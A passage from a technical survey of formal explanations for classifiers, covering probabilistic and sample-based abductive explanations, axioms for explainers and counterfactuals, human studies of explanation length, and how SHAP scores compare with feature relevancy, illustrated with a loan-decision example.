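Relevancy now depends on the threshold, and not in a regular way.

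| Threshold T | Subset-minimal explanations | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/2 | ∅ | none |
| above 1/2, up to 5/8 | {1}, {3}, {4} | income, guarantor, record |
| above 5/8, up to 3/4 | {1}, {4} | income, record |
| above 3/4 | {1, 3}, {1, 4} | income, guarantor, record |

As T rises, the guarantor becomes relevant, then irrelevant, then relevant again. Income is necessary only when T is above 3/4. The removal test for relevancy is also no longer reliable. When T = 1/2, {2, 4} reaches the threshold but {2} does not, so the test would classify the clean record (feature 4) as relevant, although no feature is relevant at that threshold.

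The deletion algorithm relies on monotonicity to ensure that a feature it has kept stays indispensable and that a set is minimal if no single feature can be removed. Without monotonicity, both can fail. Suppose the algorithm tests the loan features in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 with T = 1/2. It drops income and the guarantor because the probability of rejection stays at 1/2. It keeps the clean record because {2} alone gives only 3/8. Then it drops savings and returns {4}. With savings gone, the record could be dropped too, because the empty set reaches 1/2.

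Confirming that a probabilistic explanation is subset-minimal may require checking all its subsets. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) use a weaker condition in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*. They call an explanation locally minimal if removing any single feature takes it below the threshold, even if removing several at once would not.

A small artificial example shows the difference between local minimality and subset-minimality. Suppose a bank grades income and savings as low, medium or high, and rejects an applicant if both grades are medium or neither is. For an applicant with two medium grades, fixing both guarantees rejection. Fixing only one lowers the probability of rejection to 1/3, but fixing neither gives a probability of 5/9. With T = 1/2, the pair of features is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

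This seems to be rare in practice. Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8 per cent of the explanations found by removing single features were subset-minimal. But their algorithm, as printed, goes through the features only once, and the loan example shows that one pass can return a set that isn't even locally minimal. Repeating the pass until no more features can be removed would fix this, but would require extra checks.

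Each check is also harder than before, because it has to count inputs instead of looking for one counterexample. Izza and colleagues estimate the count in two ways. An approximate model counter estimates the number of solutions of a formula to within a chosen factor. The other method, sampling, runs the classifier on N random inputs that match the fixed features. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

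N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence requires 18,445 inputs, however many features there are. The algorithm uses a higher confidence level for each check so that the whole run is still reliable.

They tested sampling on random forests and the model counter on binarized neural networks, whose hidden neurons output only −1 or 1. The networks distinguished pairs of handwritten digits. The ranges below span the averages for the individual datasets.

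| Classifier | Threshold | Features in an AXp | Features in a probabilistic explanation | Seconds per probabilistic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests, 17 datasets | 0.95 | 2.2–21.5 | 1.7–8.9 | 0.13–6.6 |
| Binarized networks, 7 digit pairs | 0.99 | 18.6–29.7 | 9.0–12.6 | 28–345 |

The average explanation length fell most on a radar dataset with 34 features, from 21.5 to 2.9. For the networks, the shorter explanations were slow to compute compared with an ordinary AXp, which took only about half a second. For one digit pair, 11 of 100 tests timed out. For decision trees, an exact method can find the smallest probabilistic explanations, and the average lengths from the two methods differed by at most 0.2 features on all eight datasets.

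These explanations are much shorter, but their probabilities are for inputs drawn uniformly from the feature space, not for the inputs the classifier receives in use. Setting the free pixels of a digit at random produces mostly noise. If fixing ten pixels makes the classifier answer "8" for 99 per cent of such images, it may do so for a much smaller share of real digits.

### A sample of inputs

A solver needs a complete description of the classifier, which a bank may want to keep secret. An outsider can still collect a sample of inputs and their classes. Cooper and Amgoud define a weak AXp relative to a dataset as a set of features such that every input in the dataset that matches the explained input on those features has the same class as it. Here is a small sample of loan decisions.

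| Applicant in the sample | Class | Differs from the rejected applicant on |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0), the rejected applicant | 0 | |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2, 4 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |

Only the approved applicants can be counterexamples, so the CXps relative to this sample are {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. The AXps are {4}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and all four features are relevant. But {4} and {1, 2} don't guarantee rejection under the bank's actual rule, which approves (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Savings seem relevant only because the sample has too few applicants with savings.

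*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* calls sample-based AXps optimistic and sample-based CXps pessimistic. As the sample grows, an AXp may need more features, while a CXp may need fewer. A sample-based CXp is at least a weak CXp of the real classifier, because its witness is a real input. For example, changing features 1 and 4 would get the applicant the loan, although changing feature 1 alone would be enough. A sample-based AXp is not guaranteed to be even a weak AXp of the real classifier, and two of them for opposite decisions can fit the same unseen applicant.

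Checking a set of features is simple because it requires no search. For a sample of n inputs with m features, a program compares at most m values in each of the n rows, so the time is proportional to the size of the data, O(mn). The classifier can be arbitrarily complex because the program does not use its internal structure.

The deletion algorithm would take O(m²n) time if it repeated this check for each feature. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* reduces this to O(mn) by keeping a counter for each row of another class. The counter records how many of the features still in the set distinguish the row from the instance. Dropping a feature lowers the counters of the rows it distinguishes. If a counter reaches zero, its row is a counterexample, so the algorithm keeps the feature and restores the counters.

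CXps are also easy to find. Each row with a different class gives one weak CXp, so there are at most n CXps, and comparing the rows in pairs finds all of them in O(mn²) time. These CXps determine which features are relevant to the sample. The number of AXps can still be exponential, and deciding whether there is one with at most k features is NP-complete.

The experiments used 30 real datasets with 1,000 to more than a million rows and 10 to 250 features. For each dataset, the reported time is the mean over ten randomly chosen instances. The table shows the slowest dataset for each task.

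| Task | Longest time |
|---|---|
| One CXp | 16.3 s |
| All CXps | 31,176 s (8.7 hours) |
| One AXp | 71.3 s |
| One smallest AXp | 66.8 s |
| 10,000 AXps | 139.2 s |
| Relevant and necessary features | 1.12 s |

The times for AXps and for relevant and necessary features exclude the time needed to find the CXps first. That step can add several hours to the 1.12 seconds, although it took more than 250 seconds for only seven datasets.

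Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, asked which sample-based explanations remain correct whatever data are added to the sample. They call this property monotonicity too, but it concerns adding inputs to the sample, not adding features to an explanation. They found that an explanation has this property exactly when the sample contains every possible input that matches it, all with class c.

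A logical operation called consensus produces such explanations. Each row of the sample is a rule that fixes all the features. If there is a rule for every value of some feature, and these rules give the same class and are otherwise compatible, that feature can be dropped and the remaining conditions combined. In the loan sample, adding the rejected applicant (0, 0, 0, 0) would make {1, 3, 4} a consensus explanation, since the sample would then contain both the applicant with savings and the one without. For {1, 3} to be one, the sample would need all four applicants who have neither an income nor a guarantor.

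To test a set of features, a program counts the matching rows with class c and compares that count with the number of possible matching inputs. An instance has at most n consensus explanations, and listing them all takes O(n²m) time. This listing includes the smallest ones, whereas finding a smallest ordinary sample-based AXp is NP-hard.

Consensus explanations can also prove facts about the real classifier's features:

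- A feature outside some consensus explanation is not necessary.
- A feature is necessary if some row has another class and differs from the instance only on that feature.
- A feature is relevant if it is the only one shared by a consensus explanation and a weak CXp from the sample.

For example, suppose the sample proves that {1, 3} is a weak AXp and contains the approved applicant (0, 1, 1, 1), whose weak CXp is {3, 4}. Then the guarantor must be relevant. These tests are never wrong, but they may not determine whether a feature is relevant.

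Mencía and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. One of these, the car dataset, contains every possible combination of values, so its explanations are the same as those of the full classifier.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Mean size of smallest explanation | Instances with a proven necessary feature | Instances with a feature proven relevant only by the third test | Mean seconds per instance |
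|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo animals | 59 | 16 | 15.0 | 7% | 3% | 0.0005 |
| Chess | 3,196 | 36 | 33.7 | 32% | 28% | 2.13 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 6 | 2.1 | 76% | 24% | 0.22 |

On the zoo and chess data, the explanations keep almost every feature. Adding data shortens them only slowly, because leaving k yes/no features free requires 2ᵏ matching rows. The chess data has 3,196 rows, so a consensus explanation could leave at most 11 of the 36 features free, and the best one left five. Even a million rows would free at most 19. Mencía and colleagues accept longer explanations in exchange for the guarantee and recommend the method as a check on shorter ones. A user who can query the classifier can also get its predictions for the missing rows. One query shows whether a single yes/no feature can be left free, and this is the same single-change test that decides whether the feature is necessary.

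## Formal properties of good explanations and which of them conflict

A bank that explains its decisions from a sample may give two people explanations that contradict each other. Suppose the sample contains these four loan applicants, each with exactly one AXp relative to it.

| Applicant | Class | AXp relative to the sample |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | {1} income |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | {1, 3} no income, no guarantor |
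| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | {3, 4} guarantor, clean record |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | {4} no clean record |

If {1} is right, an income is enough for approval, and if {4} is right, a blemished record is enough for rejection. An applicant with both would have to be approved and rejected, so at least one explanation must be wrong. Both are wrong under the bank's actual rule, which rejects (1, 0, 0, 0) despite the income and approves (1, 1, 0, 0) despite the blemished record.

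### Axioms for explainers

In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) investigated which desirable properties an explanation method can have together. They treat an explainer as a function L that takes a classifier κ, a dataset 𝒟 and an input x from that dataset, and returns a set L(𝒟, x) of explanations. Each explanation E is a set of feature-value pairs, such as {(income, 1)}. Each input is also a set of such pairs, so E ⊆ x means that x has all the values in E.

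The properties are called axioms. An explainer satisfies an axiom only if the axiom holds for every classifier, every dataset and every input in the dataset.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation uses only the input's own values. | E ⊆ x |
| Validity | No input in the dataset fits the explanation but has another class. | no y ∈ 𝒟 has E ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x) |
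| Success | Every input has an explanation. | L(𝒟, x) ≠ ∅ |
| Coherence | No possible input fits explanations of two different classes. | if κ(x) ≠ κ(x′), E ∈ L(𝒟, x) and E′ ∈ L(𝒟, x′), then E ∪ E′ gives some feature two values |
| Irreducibility | Without any one of its values, the explanation would fit an input in the dataset that has another class. | for each p ∈ E, some y ∈ 𝒟 has E ∖ {p} ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x) |
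| Completeness | The explainer leaves out no valid explanation. | if E ⊆ x and E is valid on 𝒟, then E ∈ L(𝒟, x) |
| Monotonicity | Adding data never removes an explanation. | if 𝒟 ⊆ 𝒟′, then L(𝒟, x) ⊆ L(𝒟′, x) |
| Counter-monotonicity | Adding data never creates an explanation. | if 𝒟 ⊆ 𝒟′, then L(𝒟′, x) ⊆ L(𝒟, x) |

Monotonicity here is about adding data, as it was for consensus explanations. Irreducibility and completeness also have "strong" versions, in which counterexamples can come from anywhere in the feature space instead of only from the dataset. Despite the name, these versions are weaker, because every counterexample in the dataset is also in the feature space.

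Feasibility and validity are the two halves of the definition of a weak AXp relative to a dataset. Amgoud and colleagues accordingly prove that an explainer satisfies both exactly when everything it returns is such a weak AXp. This is close to a restatement of the definition, and it even admits an explainer that never returns anything. The theorem is more useful as a starting point, because further axioms narrow the family down:

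- With completeness, only one explainer is left, which returns all the weak AXps relative to the dataset.
- With irreducibility, an explainer can return only AXps relative to the dataset.
- With monotonicity, it can return only weak AXps of the classifier itself. No explanation may disappear as the data grow, so each must still be valid when the dataset has become the whole feature space.

### Why success, coherence and irreducibility conflict

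No explainer satisfies feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility together. Amgoud and colleagues prove this with three inputs and three classes, but two classes are enough, as the example of the four loan applicants shows.

The approved applicant (1, 0, 0, 1) and the rejected applicant (0, 0, 0, 1) differ only in income, so any valid explanation of the approval must include income. Income also distinguishes her from the other rejected applicant, (0, 0, 1, 0), so irreducibility leaves {1} as the only possible explanation of her approval. That second rejected applicant differs from the approved (0, 0, 1, 1) only in the credit record, which leaves {4} as the only explanation of the rejection. Success requires the explainer to return both {1} and {4}. This violates coherence, because an applicant with an income and a blemished record fits both the explanation for approval and the one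 for rejection.

This argument relies on validity, which is not one of the four listed properties but follows from success, feasibility and coherence. Suppose an explanation of x also fits a dataset input y of a different class. Success and feasibility guarantee that y has an explanation made of its own values. Then y would fit both explanations, which would violate coherence.

An explainer has to violate one of the properties. It could return {1, 4} for the approved applicant, which is coherent with {4} for the rejected one but reducible on this sample. It could return no explanation for one of the applicants. Or it could return {1} for the approved applicant and {4} for the rejected one, which contradict each other.

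Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023), proved an earlier version of this result and explored giving up success. They treat each subset-minimal explanation as an argument for a class. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes but some input could fit both. The method then looks for sets in which no two arguments attack each other and some member attacks each argument outside the set. One example with seven inputs has eight arguments and nine such sets. The best of these sets explain six of the seven inputs, so at least one input would get no explanation.

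Amgoud and colleagues would rather give up irreducibility. They argue that laws on automated decisions call for an explanation in every case, which supports success, and that explanations should not be wrong, which supports coherence. The loan sample also supports their choice. Under the bank's actual rule, {1, 4} is an AXp of the approval, so neither feature is superfluous. The clean record looks superfluous only because the sample lacks the rejected applicant (1, 0, 0, 0). Irreducibility on a sample can therefore rule out a correct explanation and require an incorrect one.

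Irreducibility also conflicts with monotonicity and with counter-monotonicity if the explainer satisfies feasibility, validity and success. Suppose the bank adds the approved applicant (1, 1, 0, 0) to the sample. The explanation {4} for the rejected (0, 0, 1, 0) is no longer valid, and the irreducible ones are now {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. The explainer has to drop its old explanation, which violates monotonicity, and return a new one, which violates counter-monotonicity.

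Two more conflicts involve completeness. A complete explainer must return every valid set, including {1} and {4}, so it can't be coherent. Even under strong completeness, an explainer must return the full input, which usually contains superfluous values, so strong irreducibility fails. For explainers that satisfy feasibility and validity, every conflict between the axioms contains one of these five conflicts.

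### Coherence on the zoo data

Amgoud and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of 101 zoo animals, described by 16 features and divided into seven classes, and a classifier assumed to label all 101 correctly. Every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal, so "gives milk" is an abductive explanation (AXp), relative to the data, for classifying the antelope as a mammal. Similarly, "has feathers" is an AXp for classifying the crow as a bird. No animal in the data both gives milk and has feathers, but the feature space contains inputs that do, and under the two explanations these inputs would have to be both mammals and birds.

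One repair keeps only irrefutable explanations, which are weak AXps relative to the data that don't clash with any weak AXp for an input of another class. Every input has at least one, because its full list of values can't clash with anything. A program can find a subset-minimal one in polynomial time. For the antelope, however, the program returned an explanation with 14 of the 16 features, including that the antelope has a tail, does not fly and is not venomous. Removing any of the 14 would make the explanation refutable.

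The size of the explanations depends on the data. For the four loan applicants, the minimal irrefutable explanations have only two features each. All four are also AXps of the bank's actual rule, though the method does not guarantee this.

The other repair is to train a simple surrogate classifier that agrees with the original on the whole dataset, and to explain the surrogate instead. A large enough decision tree can always do this. On the zoo data, Amgoud and colleagues obtained a tree that tests for milk first. The tree's AXp for the antelope is again "gives milk", while the explanation for the crow becomes "gives no milk and has feathers". These explanations are coherent, and the antelope's has one feature instead of 14.

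The surrogate's explanations are coherent because they hold for its whole feature space. If explanations of two classes fitted the same input, the surrogate would have to assign that input to both classes. For the same reason, weak AXps of any classifier are coherent if they hold for its whole feature space. But the surrogate tree may disagree with the original classifier on inputs outside the data, and Amgoud and colleagues describe the choice of surrogate as essentially arbitrary.

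The earlier sample of five loan applicants shows how far this can go wrong. It contained the rejected applicants (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0) and the approved (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). On this sample, one can satisfy coherence and irreducibility together by using only these four explanations:

- approval: a guarantor
- approval: an income and savings
- rejection: no guarantor and no income
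- rejection: no guarantor and no savings

Together, these explanations are coherent and fit all five decisions, but they describe the rule of the second bank from earlier instead of the rule used to make the decisions. An applicant who relied on them might find a guarantor and still be rejected for a blemished record. Coherence ensures that some classifier fits all the explanations, but that classifier may not be the one that made the decisions.

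### Which explainer satisfies which axioms

All the explainers in the table satisfy feasibility, validity and success.

| What the explainer returns | Coherence | Irreducibility | Strong irreducibility | Completeness | Strong completeness | Monotonicity | Counter-monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak AXps, whole feature space | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| All AXps, whole feature space | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
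| All weak AXps, dataset | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| All AXps, dataset | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The full input | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Irrefutable explanations | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Weak AXps of a surrogate | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Ordinary AXps satisfy strong irreducibility but fail irreducibility, only because the latter requires counterexamples to come from the dataset. The two explainers that use the whole feature space don't depend on the dataset, so adding data can't change the explanations they return.

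The table also shows a weakness of the axioms. An explainer that repeats the input satisfies six of the eight main axioms, as many as any other in the table, although Amgoud and colleagues call its answers useless. Counting axioms this way gives them equal weight, and no axiom directly limits the length of an explanation. Irreducibility comes closest because it forbids superfluous features, but an irreducible explanation can still be long.

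### Axioms for counterfactual explanations

Amgoud and Cooper use the same approach for counterfactual explanations in their 2026 paper. Their explainers use the whole feature space, so L(x) depends only on the classifier and the input. An explanation E is again a set of feature-value pairs and can be either a necessary reason or a sufficient reason. A necessary reason lists values that the input has and would have to lose to get another class, while a sufficient reason lists values that would lead to another class if the input had them.

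| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every input has an explanation. | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. | ∅ ∉ L(x) |
| Equivalence | Inputs of the same class have the same explanations. | if κ(x) = κ(x′), then L(x) = L(x′) |
| Feasibility | E contains only values of x. | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | E contains only values that all inputs of x's class share. | E ⊆ y whenever κ(y) = κ(x) |
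| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly the values in E always changes the class, whatever the new values are. | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) whenever x ∖ y = E |
| Novelty | E contains no value of x. | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Strong validity | No input with the values in E has x's class. | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) whenever E ⊆ y |
| Weak validity | Giving x the values in E changes its class. | κ(x with E) ≠ κ(x) |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of these axioms are impossible. All seven include the success axiom, because an explainer that never returns anything satisfies the other eight axioms.

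Two of the results follow directly from the definitions. Success, feasibility and weak validity conflict because assigning x the values it already has changes nothing. Success, non-triviality, feasibility and novelty conflict because only the empty set both consists of x's values and contains none of them.

Three other conflicts concern what a whole class has in common. Success and non-triviality conflict with coreness, with equivalence plus feasibility, and with equivalence plus novelty. To satisfy any of these combinations, an explanation would have to consist of values that every input in the class has or, with novelty, that none has. The class of rejected loan applicants has no such values, because some applicants have an income and some don't, and the same is true of savings, guarantors and clean records.

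Success also conflicts with the combination of novelty and strong validity. For example, the rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 1) has savings and a clean record. Any new values for her must come from the opposite applicant, (1, 0, 1, 0), who has an income and a guarantor. The bank rejects that applicant too, so no set of new values rules out a rejection.

The remaining conflict is among success, feasibility and sceptical validity. Because of it, an input can have CXps but no necessary reason in Amgoud and Cooper's sense. They illustrate this with a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and her favourite activity.

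| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | **cinema** | mountain |

Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the classifier chooses the cinema. The CXps are {temperature} and {activity}, because hot weather would lead to the beach and a preference for skiing would lead to the mountain. Neither is a necessary reason, because the classifier would still choose the cinema if the weather became mild or if she preferred climbing. Changing both features doesn't guarantee another outcome either, because mild weather and skiing also lead to the cinema. No set of current feature values satisfies sceptical validity, so the decision has no necessary reason.

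### Five types of counterfactual

The compatible axioms lead to five types of explanation. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies the axioms listed for a type exactly when it returns only explanations of that type. Sceptical types guarantee a different class under any change or completion that the definition allows, while the credulous type requires only one input with a different class.

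| Type | Axioms | Does every input have one? | Examples for the friend who likes reading on a freezing day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | coreness, non-triviality | no | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | feasibility, sceptical validity | no | none |
| Global sufficient reason | strong validity | yes | hot; freezing and skiing |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | novelty, strong validity | no | hot; mild and climbing |
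| Credulous sufficient reason | novelty, weak validity | yes | hot; skiing |

Skiing is only a credulous reason, since it leads to the mountain in freezing weather but to the cinema in mild weather. "Freezing and skiing" rules out the cinema, but it lacks novelty because it includes a value that is already true. The new values and the support of a conjunctive counterfactual together form a global sufficient reason of this kind.

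On a hot day, by contrast, "hot" is a necessary reason for choosing the beach, and even a global one. The classifier chooses the beach only when it is hot, so any other temperature would change its decision.

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods return credulous sufficient reasons. These include methods that minimize a distance or the number of changed features, and also CXps if one adds the new values. (Their list of such CXps for the friend who likes reading contains only "hot", but by their own definition "skiing" belongs there too.)

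They are much harsher about CXps that omit the new values. They write that when features have more than two values, such explanations guarantee only that some change exists and are of no use to a human user. This goes too far, since such a CXp still shows which features to change, and a witness supplies the missing values. With yes/no features, the objection doesn't apply, and the CXps are exactly the subset-minimal sceptical necessary reasons.

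Some types of explanation are also harder to find than others. For yes/no features, finding a sceptical sufficient reason takes one evaluation of the classifier, on the input with every feature flipped. If the flipped input has a different class, its values are such a reason, and otherwise none exists. Finding any other type of explanation is NP-hard for classifiers given as logical formulas, but takes at most one call to a SAT solver per feature.

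### Different meanings of "necessary" and "sufficient"

Darwiche and his co-authors give the same two terms different meanings. The table compares these meanings for the rejected loan applicant, (0, 1, 0, 0).

| Term | Used by | Meaning | For the rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth | AXp | no income and no guarantor; no income and no clean record |
| Sufficient reason | Amgoud and Cooper | values that lead to another class | among others, an income (credulous); a guarantor and a clean record (sceptical) |
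| Necessary reason | Darwiche and Hirth | all the necessary features together | no income |
| Necessary reason | Darwiche and Ji | CXp | no income; no guarantor and no clean record |
| Necessary reason | Amgoud and Cooper | values whose change always changes the class | the same two, and some larger sets |

A "sufficient reason" is thus sufficient for the rejection in one vocabulary and for an approval in the other. The 2024 paper on samples also applies the term to weak AXps, which may contain superfluous features.

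The two meanings of "necessary reason" in the last two rows differ when features have more than two values. For the friend who likes reading on a freezing day, Darwiche and Ji would call "reading" a necessary reason, because "freezing" alone does not guarantee the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper would not, because the decision would still be the cinema if she preferred climbing.

### Whether these are the right properties

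The axioms determine which properties an explainer can satisfy, but not which ones matter to the people who receive the explanations. Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people better than sufficient ones because they are shorter and fewer. They cite earlier psychological work showing that people like concise explanations, but they did not test their five types of explanation on anyone. Irreducibility rests on a similar assumption about length. Some controlled experiments provide only indirect evidence about these assumptions.

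Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how the size of a decision set affects the people who use it. They invented aliens with food preferences or illnesses so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would affect whether the recommendation was correct. The decision sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the output part of each line, and each participant answered 18 questions.

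Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each version. After they excluded those who failed the practice questions and a few who took too long, 59 remained in the food version and 69 in the medical one. The table shows the estimated effects on response times for correct answers.

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more output term per line | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
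| Question about a changed fact instead of a prediction | +13.7 s | +21.0 s |

Larger decision sets also seemed slightly harder to use, but their size had no significant effect on accuracy. After correction for multiple tests, the p-values show a significant effect of size on response time only in the medical version, although the paper's text says it was the food version. An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that longer explanations increased response times and lowered satisfaction, and reported a general decline in accuracy.

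These results give moderate support to the preference for short explanations. An extra second per line is a small delay to accept for avoiding a contradiction, but the participants had all passed a practice test and were told to put accuracy first, so any difficulty would mostly slow them down rather than cause errors. The lines of a decision set also describe the classifier's behaviour in many cases, whereas an AXp is a single rule about one case. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reading a list of ten AXps than about reading one AXp with 14 features.

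Participants took the longest on the questions about a changed fact in both versions, and answered them less accurately than the prediction questions. People evidently find it hard to answer "what if" questions from rules that state when a recommendation applies. This is a reason to show users CXps directly instead of expecting them to derive them from a list of AXps.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares answers to the questions "why?" and "why this instead of that?". BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A full explanation lists everything that led to an action, and a contrastive one keeps only what distinguishes the action from a given alternative. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation contains six factors, but the contrastive explanation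 of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card keeps only two of them.

The study randomly assigned people to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing those that failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

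| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference between the two kinds | contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant difference in two |
| Median trust in the pancake robot (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.5 with contrastive explanations, 3.0 with full ones |
| Median trust in the drone (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.17 with full ones |
| Self-rated understanding | higher with contrastive explanations in one scenario of six |
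| Confidence that the system acted correctly | higher with contrastive explanations in two scenarios of six |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant. The result for understanding is weak, since one p-value of 0.04 in six tests could easily be chance. Surprisingly, giving an explanation did not significantly increase trust compared with giving none. In two scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got a full one.

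Contrastive explanations were also shorter, so the study can't separate the effect of naming an alternative from the effect of length. They worked badly when participants had a different alternative in mind. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation said why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that this is why people preferred the full explanation there, and recommends letting users name the alternative. For classifiers, this recommendation would favour targeted CXps over ordinary ones.

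None of these experiments tested AXps or CXps. In the agent study, the contrastive explanation is a shortened version of the full one, whereas a CXp need not be part of any AXp. A direct test could give people either "gives milk" or the 14-feature explanation for the antelope, then ask them to classify animals they had not seen, including some that fit explanations for two classes.

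## Relevancy as a test of feature importance scores

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is the best-known tool for scoring feature importance. Its scores should give more information than relevancy does, by measuring how much each feature mattered and in which direction. Relevancy can therefore serve as a test of the scores, because one would expect an irrelevant feature to score 0 and a relevant one to have a nonzero score. SHAP scores fail this test even when computed exactly, but it remains open whether the scores or the test is at fault.

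### How SHAP scores work

SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, in which a group of players earns a sum that depends on who takes part. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the sum by giving each player the average amount that player adds when the players join in a random order.

In SHAP, the players are the features. A set S of features earns φ(S), the expected output of the classifier when the features in S have the instance's values and the others vary at random. With m features, the score of feature i is

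Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The second is what i adds at that point.

For the loan decision, the output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, φ(S) is the share of approvals among the applicants who match the rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0) on the features in S.

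| Share approved | Fixed features |
|---|---|
| 5/8 | {2} |
| 1/2 | ∅, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 3/8 | {3} |
| 1/4 | {1}, {4}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} |
| 0 | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4} |

The last row contains the six weak AXps. Savings, feature 2, raise the share in four cases. They add 1/8 to ∅ and to {3}, and 1/4 to {4} and to {3, 4}. The empty set has weight 1/4 and the other three have weight 1/12, so the score is

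1/4 · 1/8 + 1/12 · (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1/12.

The same calculation gives −3/8 for income, −1/12 for the guarantor and −1/8 for the credit record. A negative score means the applicant's value lowered the expected output. Her savings are irrelevant to the rejection, but their score is as large in absolute value as the score for her missing guarantor, which is relevant.

### The argument from irrelevancy

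Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, conclude from such cases that SHAP scores mislead people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An importance score should measure a feature's influence on the decision. Strumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to classifiers in 2010, promised that a feature without influence would get 0.
2. An irrelevant feature has no influence on the decision, since no AXp or CXp contains it. A relevant feature has some.
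3. The score should therefore be 0 for irrelevant features and only for them.
4. Exact SHAP scores violate this in both directions, so they misrepresent which features matter.

The applicant's savings show one kind of violation. The other kind is a relevant feature with a score of 0. For example, a bank might require savings from applicants who have an income and a guarantor from those who don't. (The function is one of Huang and Marques-Silva's, but the loan story is added.) An applicant with all three items gets the loan, and the AXps are {income, savings} and {savings, guarantor}. Income is therefore relevant, but its SHAP score is exactly 0. Fixing her income raises the share of approvals from 3/4 to 1 if only her savings are already fixed, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if only her guarantor is. These effects have equal weight and cancel, and fixing her income changes nothing in the remaining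 cases.

Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect a mismatch. For d-DNNF circuits, computing exact SHAP scores takes polynomial time, but deciding relevancy is NP-complete. If a score of 0 always meant "irrelevant", computing the scores would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore warn that any corrected score is unlikely to be quick to compute.

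### How often the two disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four features, with 16 decisions each.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of functions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature does not score 0 | 65,320 | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% | 105,184 |
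| A relevant feature scores 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| A relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% | 5,728 |

The percentages overstate how common the problems are for a single decision, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 decisions has the problem. Of the 1,048,576 decisions in all, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10 per cent, and a relevant feature scores 0 in at most 4.1 per cent. The original bank's rule is one of the functions with fewer problems. None of its 16 applicants has an irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one, although four have ties.

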